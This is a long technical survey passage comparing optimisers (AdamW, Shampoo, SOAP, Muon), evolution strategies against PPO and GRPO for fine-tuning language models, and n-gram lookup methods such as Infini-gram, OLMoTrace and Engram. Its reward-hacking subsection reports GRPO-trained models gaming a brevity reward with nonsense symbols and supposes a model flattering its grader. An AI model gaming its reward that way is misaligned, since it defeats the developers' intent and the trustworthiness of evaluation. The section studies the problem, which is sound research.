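AdamW uses much less information. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v, and it moves the parameter in proportion to m/√v. If one parameter's gradient is consistently 100 times another's, both parameters still move by about the same amount. AdamW ignores any relationship between parameters, so developers can divide its data among thousands of GPUs in any way they like, whereas a method that treats a layer as a matrix needs the whole matrix in one place. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, consider this simplicity the main reason AdamW and similar methods overshadowed second-order ones.

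Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, is a compromise. For a layer whose gradient is the matrix G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, called L and R, which record how the rows and the columns vary together. The update is

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, L and R have 34 million entries between them, about twice as many as the layer has weights. Computing matrix roots is slow, so programs usually refresh them only every few steps. SOAP, a later variant, uses L and R to find better coordinates and then runs Adam, the algorithm AdamW is based on, in those coordinates. Khona and colleagues found that refreshing the coordinates every ten steps was harmless in small models, but training an 8-billion-parameter model this way diverged. Training became stable once they refreshed the coordinates at every step and included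 the newest gradient.

### How Muon orthogonalises an update

Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon in 2024. It also treats a layer's gradient as a matrix but stores neither L nor R. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and changes the output in one direction. A component's strength is called its singular value. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, then orthogonalises M by keeping its components and setting all their singular values to one. If M = UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ, the update is UVᵀ.

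For a gradient with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), AdamW's first step divides each entry by its own size, so all four weights move by the same amount. This shifts the layer's two outputs together and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The gradient has a component that affects the difference, but its singular value is 0.05, compared with 1.95 for the main component. Muon sets both singular values to one, which gives an update with rows (0.05, 1.00) and (1.00, −0.05).

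Finding the components explicitly is slow on a GPU. Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which numerical analysts have studied for decades and which needs only matrix multiplications. It scales M so that no singular value exceeds one, and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round leaves the singular vectors unchanged and replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five rounds, a value of 0.05 becomes 0.17, 0.57, 1.20, 0.94 and finally 0.76, while a value of 0.9 ends at 0.68. The two values start 18-fold apart and end close together, though neither ends at exactly one.

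Muon stores one extra number per weight instead of AdamW's two. It updates only the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the other parameters, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors.

### Gains over AdamW

Muon is known for the claim that it is about twice as efficient as AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats this claim, explaining that Muon reaches the same error in roughly half the steps. But a Muon step takes longer, and other measurements show smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters was equivalent to about 10 per cent of the training tokens, or 20 to 30 per cent for a variant called MuonH. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many comparisons also change something else, such as the weight decay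 or how the learning rate is set.

In the largest comparison here, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. These models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Muon and SOAP reached a lower training error than AdamW, and their advantage grew with batch size, the amount of text processed before each update. AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Larger batches are useful because they let more GPUs work in parallel.

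The scores on standard tests were less consistent. The 72-billion-parameter Muon model used batches twice as large as its AdamW counterpart, while the two smaller models used the same batch size.

| Average score, % | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
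| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon scored about three points higher in mathematics at one size and about three points lower at the other, so single scores are weak evidence for either algorithm. The lower training error is stronger evidence.

How much time Muon saves depends on how long orthogonalisation takes. *Gram Newton-Schulz* (Zhang, Amsel and colleagues, 2026) puts this at between 2 and 17 per cent of total training time, depending on the batch size and on how developers divide the work among GPUs. The paper's version of orthogonalisation does most of the calculation on the smaller matrix XXᵀ and takes 40 to 50 per cent less time, with almost no effect on perplexity. In a speed test of the Kimi K2 model on 256 GPUs, NVIDIA measured 1,029 trillion useful operations per second per GPU with Muon, about 2 per cent fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW.

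Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) got different results with small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, they trained language models with 18 and 34 million parameters and two small image classifiers. Given the same amount of data, Muon did better in all 20 paired comparisons. Given the same amount of time, it still did better on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7 per cent better on language, because Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With one randomly chosen configuration, its expected result was 14 per cent worse than its best, compared with 8 per cent for AdamW. The study used unoptimised code and batches of only 4,096 tokens for language, so its timings are weak evidence about large models.

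A lower pretraining error may not lead to a better model after later training either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW models did better than Muon models after fine-tuning once the pretraining dataset was large enough. Larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter. This is a serious concern for Muon, since developers fine-tune nearly every model they release.

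Several developers have adopted Muon anyway. Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error, and Zhipu AI used it for GLM-5. DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. These models show that Muon works at very large scale, but measuring how much better it is than AdamW would take a second training run of the same size.

### Does Muon use curvature?

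Muon never computes a Hessian or a Fisher matrix, so calling it a second-order method is justified only if its update approximates a second-order update. Khona and colleagues argue that it does by comparing Muon with Shampoo. If L and R are computed from the current gradient alone, with no averaging over earlier steps, then Shampoo's update L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) is exactly UVᵀ, the orthogonalized gradient. But a single gradient gives a poor estimate of curvature, which Shampoo improves by averaging over many steps.

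Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, start from Newton's method instead. They approximate a layer's curvature as K-FAC does, with one matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs, and assume that the error in the current weights has no preferred direction. The best step is then the orthogonalised form of G(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, where Z holds the layer's inputs. Apart from a constant factor, ZZᵀ is the matrix that GPTQ inverts. Muon leaves it out, which would be harmless if the inputs varied equally in all directions, but in practice they vary very unequally. Putting the matrix back gave the improvement that the theory predicted, though it was small. Training a GPT-2 model took 6 per cent fewer steps and about 4 per cent less time than with Muon.

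In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested the theory that Muon works because it gives every component the right strength. If so, other strengths should do worse. Their algorithm Freon uses the update (GGᵀ)^(−c)G, which turns each singular value σ of the gradient G into σ^(1−2c). Setting c = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and c = ½ gives Muon. When c is above ½, the weakest components of the gradient become the strongest in the update, yet c = ⅔ and c = ¾ performed about as well as Muon. They also built Kaon, an "absurd optimizer" that replaces the singular values with random noise, and it too closely matched Muon.

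An algorithm that deleted only the largest singular values did better than gradient descent but worse than Muon. Shrinking those values therefore helps, but not enough to match Muon.

Shumaylov and colleagues attribute Muon's success to how little its best step size changes during training. In a simplified regression problem, gradient descent made more progress than Muon when each could use the best possible step size at every update. But the best step size for gradient descent varied widely between updates, while Muon's stayed nearly constant. This suits Muon to real training, where the step size is fixed in advance. They admit that their explanation can be used to diagnose a training run afterwards but not to predict one.

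These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that Muon needs singular values of exactly one. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that an optimiser should treat a layer as a matrix, because Kaon and Freon keep the gradient's components and change only their strengths. The language models were also small, about the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters in one set of tests. At 30 billion parameters, Khona and colleagues found that exact orthogonalisation and SOAP, which tracks far more of the gradient's structure, each gave a slightly lower training error than Newton–Schulz. These differences suggest that the details may matter more in large models.

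GPTQ is a stronger example of a second-order revival than Muon. It inverts a real Hessian, although one for a simpler error, and the inverse improves its rounding. Muon is related to second-order methods through Shampoo, but curvature may explain little of its success.

### If the theory is wrong

Muon's measured gains would remain valid even if the second-order explanation were false. Researchers have accepted unexplained methods before, including S4's matrix. A mistaken theory can also lead to a useful algorithm, and Muon's designers arrived at an update that is a special case of Shampoo's formula.

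The explanation matters more for deciding what to try next. If Muon approximates Newton's method, better estimates of curvature should keep improving it, as they did for Du and Su. If it works by keeping the best step size steady, computing those estimates is mostly wasted effort, and developers should look for the update that does this with the least computation. A result from Akhtar and colleagues supports using less computation. In a single run, cutting Newton–Schulz from five rounds to three saved 22 per cent of the training time and increased the error by less than 1 per cent.

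A method without a reliable theory is also harder to trust outside the conditions in which people have tested it. Neither explanation led anyone to expect that AdamW would overtake Muon after fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues call the result surprising. They explain it by comparing the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong ones with the spread of the wrong scores. Training a 30-billion-parameter model with Kaon would test the curvature theory more directly, because exact orthogonalisation had a slight advantage at that size.

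## Evolution strategies: training without gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) train a model without computing a gradient, which Muon, AdamW and Shampoo all need. The program changes all the parameters at random and scores the changed model. After many trials, it moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the method in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s for engineering problems where they could test a design but had no formula to differentiate. ES now competes with reinforcement learning as a way to fine-tune language models.

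### Estimating a slope from random trials

Let f(θ) be the score of a model with parameters θ, where higher is better. ES draws N random vectors ε₁ to ε_N, scales them by a small number σ, and scores each variant θ + σεᵢ. The gradient estimate is

g = (1/Nσ) Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

so high-scoring variants pull the estimate in their own direction. Some programs also try the opposite of each change. Such an antithetic pair gives

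g = ε × [f(θ + σε) − f(θ − σε)] / 2σ

For f = −θ² at θ = 1, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the scores at θ + σε = 1.1 and θ − σε = 0.9 are −1.21 and −0.81. Their difference is −0.4, and dividing by 2σ = 0.2 gives −2, which equals the true gradient, −2θ. The match is exact because f is quadratic. For f = −θ³, the estimate would be −3.01 instead of −3.

The score can be anything that returns a number, such as whether a program passes its tests. Backpropagation needs a function it can differentiate.

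### Why a billion parameters looked hopeless

A random change to a single parameter can only raise or lower it, but nearly every random change to a billion parameters is almost perpendicular to the gradient. For d parameters, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and an estimate of it from N trials is about √(N/(N + d)). With thirty trials and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00017, and raising it to 0.7 would take about a billion trials per update.

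In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used ES to train small networks for games and simulated robots, and did about as well as reinforcement learning. Other researchers followed, but their networks had at most a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) write in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that this early work needed populations of 10,000 or more variants per update. But Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give 1,440 as the largest population in the 2017 OpenAI study. Either number would require a lot of computation with a large language model.

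### Small adjustments, seeds and low-rank noise

A pretrained language model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning brings out, so it needs only a small adjustment, and many different adjustments seem to work. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with a population of just 30 variants in models with billions of parameters, which they list among their most surprising results. Larger models may need fewer variants than smaller ones. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

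Training from scratch is much harder. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model with evolution strategies, their best result required a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. The model reached a lower error than a transformer trained on batches of the same size, but that transformer used plain gradient descent rather than AdamW.

Memory was another obstacle. At two bytes per number, one random vector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. But a computer generates random numbers from a formula, and the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. The program can therefore store a seed of a few bytes, add the noise to the model one layer at a time, score the variant, and then regenerate the same noise to subtract it. Salimans and colleagues already used seeds in 2017.

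The remaining cost is running many variants at once. If each has its own version of every weight matrix, a GPU spends most of its time fetching weights that it uses only once. EGGROLL, the algorithm of Sarkar and colleagues, builds the noise for a matrix M from two short vectors, a and b. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that means 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The layer's output for an input u is then

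(M + σabᵀ)u = Mu + σa(bᵀu)

All the variants share M, so the GPU can calculate Mu for thousands of them in one large multiplication, and the second term adds very little work. Each change has rank one, but the average of thousands of them can have full rank, so the update can still alter the matrix in any direction.

Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up over the naive form for large populations, reaching up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model. They explain on their project page that Qiu's group had avoided the slow case by using few variants and having each one answer hundreds of questions.

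Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that rank-one noise adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, if the score is roughly linear near the current parameters. They also replaced EGGROLL's antithetic pairs with one trial per direction. Given equal time, single trials did better than pairs in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

### Results against PPO and GRPO

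In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and backpropagation makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. PPO, an older algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict the score. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the average score for a group of answers to the same question.

Qiu and colleagues, who presented their work at ICML 2026, tested ES mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The GRPO column shows the best of four variants for each model.

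| Model | Before training, % | PPO, % | Best GRPO, % | ES, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

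ES scored highest in every row of the comparison using the same settings throughout, although the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. On standard maths benchmarks, ES only roughly matched published reinforcement-learning models. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success at Sudoku from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent.

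Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce ES's lead on Countdown in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. Using Qiu's ES code, they found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by no more than three or four points. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 56.4 per cent on Countdown and ES 53.0. Both scores are well above those in the table, so the test conditions probably differed, but GRPO's score rose far more than ES's. Qiu's GRPO baseline may therefore have been weak.

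*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports the opposite result with a newer Qwen model of 4 billion parameters. After 300 updates, ES scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on all four tasks. Neither method is reliably more accurate than the other.

### Reward hacking and variation between runs

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly, rewarding brevity but not correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to reply with a few nonsense symbols, which a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities prevented. ES earned similar rewards without any such penalty and showed no reward hacking.

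Their main explanation is that ES maximises the average score of a whole neighbourhood of models. If a hack scores 1 in one of every hundred perturbed variants and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.01. A genuine solution that scores 0.8 in every variant averages 0.8, so ES favours it. They also point out that GRPO picks each token at random, which gives it many opportunities to produce a rewarded symbol by chance, whereas their ES variants always choose the most likely token.

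This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task on one model, with four runs per setting. Averaging also protects only against fragile hacks. If a model learns to flatter its grader, slightly perturbed copies will probably flatter the grader too, and ES will reward them. Other groups have compared ES with GRPO on accuracy and forgetting, but apparently not on reward hacking.

The claim that ES varies less between runs comes from the same experiment. Qiu and colleagues report a 15.5-fold difference in standard deviation, comparing the most variable GRPO setting (0.062) with the least variable ES setting (0.004). The closest pair, 0.038 for GRPO and 0.008 for ES, differs about fivefold. Even a fivefold difference would save a developer some repeated runs, if it holds for other tasks.

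### One answer or thirty-two

When a program can check answers, a model can try many times and needs only one correct answer. Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO by this standard in August 2026. They trained the first three models below on GSM8K and tested them on six varied tasks. They trained and tested the last model on harder maths. Each figure is the average percentage of problems solved.

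| Model | One try: before | GRPO | ES | 32 tries: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

Models trained with GRPO solved more problems on the first try, while those trained with ES solved more within 32 tries. The first three models solved fewer problems in 32 tries after GRPO than before it, because GRPO concentrates probability on solutions that already work and the model stops producing rarer ones. The gains from ES were small, though, and the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on the first try.

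Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety in the population. Suppose two variants solve a problem with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If each tries once, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 75 per cent for two tries from a single model with a probability of 0.5. But training ends with one model, and their proof that this model keeps the advantage depends on conditions that may not hold in practice.

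*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, reports the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On three maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ES could no longer solve 24 problems that the original could, but it could solve 84 that the original could not. A version trained with reinforcement learning lost 106 and gained 52. The reinforcement learning version was a public model from another group, so the training algorithm was not the only difference.

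### Compute and memory

Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same estimated amount of arithmetic. For each parameter and token, they count two operations for running a model forwards and four for backpropagation. GRPO needs eight operations because it runs the model forwards, runs a copy of the original model for the penalty, and then backpropagates. ES only runs the model forwards, which takes two, so they allowed it 32 variants, each answering every question once, and allowed GRPO eight answers per question.

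Two methods that use the same amount of arithmetic can take different amounts of time. ES has to generate four times as many answers, and generation is often the slow part, but ES stores no gradients or optimiser data, which leaves memory for generating more answers at once. In a Countdown test on one GPU, Sarkar and colleagues generated 1,024 answers in parallel with EGGROLL and 64 with GRPO. In the same amount of time, EGGROLL reached 35 per cent accuracy and GRPO reached 23 per cent. They used RWKV, a recurrent model whose fixed-size state suits large batches. With Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

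So ES is competitive for fine-tuning, especially when memory is limited or the model can make many attempts. GRPO still did better on single answers in the comparison with matched arithmetic.

### Random drift and forgetting

ES moves the parameters much further than GRPO does. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, which trained one model on four tasks in turn, the total change was about 90 to 110 times as large. Most of it had nothing to do with the tasks. In directions that do not affect the score, the noise from 30 variants does not cancel, and the parameters wander at random. After T updates with step size α, the expected distance is about

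α√(dT/N)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, N = 30 and 100 updates per task), this gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

Researchers disagree about whether this drift damages the model. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under ES, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually by about 10 per cent. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found that performance on earlier tasks deteriorated when they used 300 updates per task. Even with 100, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. The instruction-following score, however, rose by 2.2 points under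 ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

Ba and colleagues also measured a large drift, but found little forgetting on most tasks they had not trained on. Erasing most of the small parameter changes barely affected the results. They attribute the earlier failure to overfitting, since Abdi's group trained on only 200 examples. Hoy's group also used 200 per task, so overfitting could explain its result too. Until someone varies the amount of data and the number of updates separately, it would be sensible for developers using ES to stop early and test for lost abilities.

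### Preferences from many contributors

In ES, machines need to share only one number per variant. Each machine knows the seeds, so it can rebuild the noise for every variant and calculate the same update. In gradient-based training, machines have to send each other large arrays of numbers. *EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues) proposes using this property of ES to let many people or groups train a shared model on their own preferences, instead of leaving the choice of values to the company that builds it. Contributors would run variants on their own computers and send back only scores.

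Conflicting preferences are difficult to combine. A simple score gives +1 when a contributor prefers a variant's answer to an alternative and −1 otherwise. Averaging these scores amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each option by its total number of pairwise wins. Suppose three people prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A. B has seven wins and A has six, so B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B. If C, which nobody ranked first, is withdrawn, the result changes and A wins by three to two.

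Lamerton and colleagues aim instead for the maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. If one option beats every other by a majority, as A does here, the rule always picks it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each option has a one-in-three chance. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) had already trained models towards this rule, using questions about favourite colours. EGGROLL-IPO takes its score from Online Identity Preference Optimisation, a training objective that leads to the same lottery.

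It did better than the simple score in three controlled experiments, which covered cycles, irrelevant options and longer answers. Both versions used EGGROLL, so the experiments support the choice of score but don't show that ES is better than gradient-based training. A public version would need contributors with hardware that can run the model. It would also need some defence against false scores, because others can rerun a variant from its seed but can't check whether a contributor really preferred its answer.

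## Word-sequence tables: n-gram statistics inside modern language models

Before the neural language models described in earlier sections, the standard kind was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting how often short word sequences occur in a body of text. N-gram models no longer compete with neural ones, but sequence counting and table lookup are back in use. Researchers search training data with an index that can count sequences of any length, and since 2026 some large language models have contained tables whose entries they look up using the last few tokens.

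### Predicting words by counting

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described models based on them in 1948. A three-word model estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it:

P(w₃ | w₁w₂) = count(w₁w₂w₃) / count(w₁w₂)

Suppose a text contains "the cat" three times, twice before "sat" and once before "ate". The model gives "sat" a probability of 2/3 and "ate" 1/3. It gives "slept" zero, so a single occurrence of "the cat slept" in a new text makes the model's perplexity on that text infinite.

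Smoothing reserves some probability for sequences that the text does not contain. One method subtracts 0.5 from each count, which leaves "sat" with 1.5/3 = 0.5 and "ate" with 0.5/3 = 0.17. The remaining 0.33 goes to other words, in proportion to how likely they are after the shorter context "cat". Slava Katz published a version of this idea, called backoff, in 1987. In 1995 Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney improved the fallback by counting how many *different* words each word follows. "Francisco" may be frequent in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after "cat".

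Smoothing doesn't make up for the shortage of data. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences, and a text of 1.4 trillion words can contain at most about 1 per cent of them. The counts also take up a lot of space. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of five-token counts for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 28 TB. Most n-gram models therefore counted sequences of at most five words and kept only the frequent ones.

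A five-word model predicts each word from only the previous four. It also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so seeing "the cat sat" doesn't help it predict "the dog sat". The neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 represented words as vectors, so what it learned about one word could also apply to similar words. Recurrent networks and transformers then used much longer contexts. N-gram models needed very little computation for each prediction, but they were less accurate, and memory limits kept them from improving by using longer sequences.

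### Infini-gram: a sorted index instead of a table

Liu and colleagues store no counts. They keep the text itself and a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", the list is:

| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
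| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the sorted list. "To be" begins the last two entries, so its count is 2, and "to be or" begins only the last, so its count is 1. A program finds the first and last match by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, however long the phrase is.

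The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 10 TB for a text whose table of five-token sequences would take up 28 TB. Liu and colleagues built it in two days on one machine with 128 processors, and counting how often a phrase occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds.

The ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the indexed text and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On new human-written text, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When at least 15 tokens matched, it did so in more than 75 per cent of cases.

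Averaging the ∞-gram model's predictions with those of a neural model lowered perplexity. With an index of 1.8 trillion tokens, the perplexity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 4.42, better than the larger model on its own. The index takes up more than 12 TB, however, so this isn't a comparison at equal memory. The combination also seemed unhelpful or even harmful for writing text, because the ∞-gram model sometimes predicts an irrelevant token and the text then goes off topic.

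### OLMoTrace: finding a model's wording in its training data

The index has been more useful for searching. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data and shows users where parts of an OLMo answer occur in it word for word.

For each position in an answer, the program looks for the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the training data. This takes only one search per position. If the answer continues "to be happy", that phrase would fall between the last two entries in the list above, and the longest match, "to be", must come at the start of one of those two entries. The program discards stretches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by BM25,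 the keyword search that did well in some tests against influence functions. Searching and retrieval take about 4.5 seconds for an average answer on a machine without a GPU.

In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem correctly, and the tool found one step of its calculation, "10 choose 4" equals 210, verbatim in the training data. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Influence functions are meant to estimate a document's effect on the answer, but they need far more computation.

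Exact matching also misses text that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each new name breaks up the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgements and found 86 per cent of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 per cent in its decisions. The decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence of where the judgements came from.

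### Engram: a table of learned vectors

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University (2026) built a table of n-grams into a language model. They observed that transformers use computation to recognise fixed phrases. In one model that other researchers had examined, the vector for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country in the first layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only by layer 6. A table could supply the representation of Diana in one step.

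The Engram module looks up the last two and the last three tokens at each position. A table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large, so a hash function, which is a fixed formula, assigns each sequence to one of a limited number of rows. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design with a simple hash function. For two tokens, the function multiplies the first token's number by the vocabulary size, adds the second token's number, and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of rows.

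With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a table of 97 rows, tokens 12 and 45 combine as 12 × 100 + 45 = 1,245. Dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 81, which is the pair's row number. Tokens 13 and 42 combine as 1,342, which also leaves 81, so the two pairs share a row. In a second table with 89 rows, they fall in rows 88 and 7. Engram uses eight tables for each sequence length, and two sequences rarely share a row in all of them. It also merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23 per cent.

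The rows contain vectors, which gradient descent trains along with the rest of the network. Engram joins the retrieved vectors and computes a key k and a value v from them, as attention does. It then compares the key with the network's current vector h for that position, which reflects the earlier context:

α = σ(h · k / √d),  output = αv

Here h and k are first rescaled to a standard size, d is the number of entries in each, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, α, acts as a gate. If the retrieved vector doesn't suit the context or comes from a collision, the gate can shrink it towards zero before the network adds it to h. In the trained model, the gates opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

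Engram keeps the n-gram model's lookup method but stores no counts and predicts no words. The neural network still makes the predictions, so n-gram lookup has returned as a component of a language model, not as a language model itself. Cheng and colleagues renamed the module Deep Sparse Embedding in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, but other researchers still call it Engram.

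### Dividing parameters between experts and memory

A mixture-of-experts model already leaves many parameters unused for each token, because it runs only some of its subnetworks, called experts. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide these unused parameters between experts and tables while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed.

The error forms a U when plotted against the share given to experts. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the error was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about 80 per cent experts and 20 per cent memory. With only 40 per cent experts, the model still did about as well as with experts alone. Below that it got worse, because a lookup of two or three tokens can't do work that depends on the wider context. The best share was 75 to 80 per cent at both amounts of training compute tested.

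They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, while the other had 55 and used the saved parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter memory. In a third model, they enlarged the memory to 18.5 billion parameters, which raised the total to about 40 billion.

| Test, score in % | Experts only, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
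|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The 27-billion-parameter Engram model scored higher than the comparison model on all 27 benchmarks in the paper. It gained 5 points in reasoning but only 0.2 on obscure facts, which is surprising for a model with an added memory. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table frees the early layers for other work. The vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the comparison model, as if the network had become deeper. This fits the explanation, though similar vectors don't prove that the layers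 do the same job.

Engram also helped with long texts. After further training on texts of 32,768 tokens, the success rate at finding several planted facts at once was 97.0 per cent with Engram and 84.2 per cent without it. An Engram model whose pretraining was stopped early, to match the other model's pretraining error, also reached 97.0 per cent. The model without Engram was already almost perfect at finding a single fact. The proposed reason for the improvement is that attention is no longer needed for neighbouring words and can be used mainly for distant ones.

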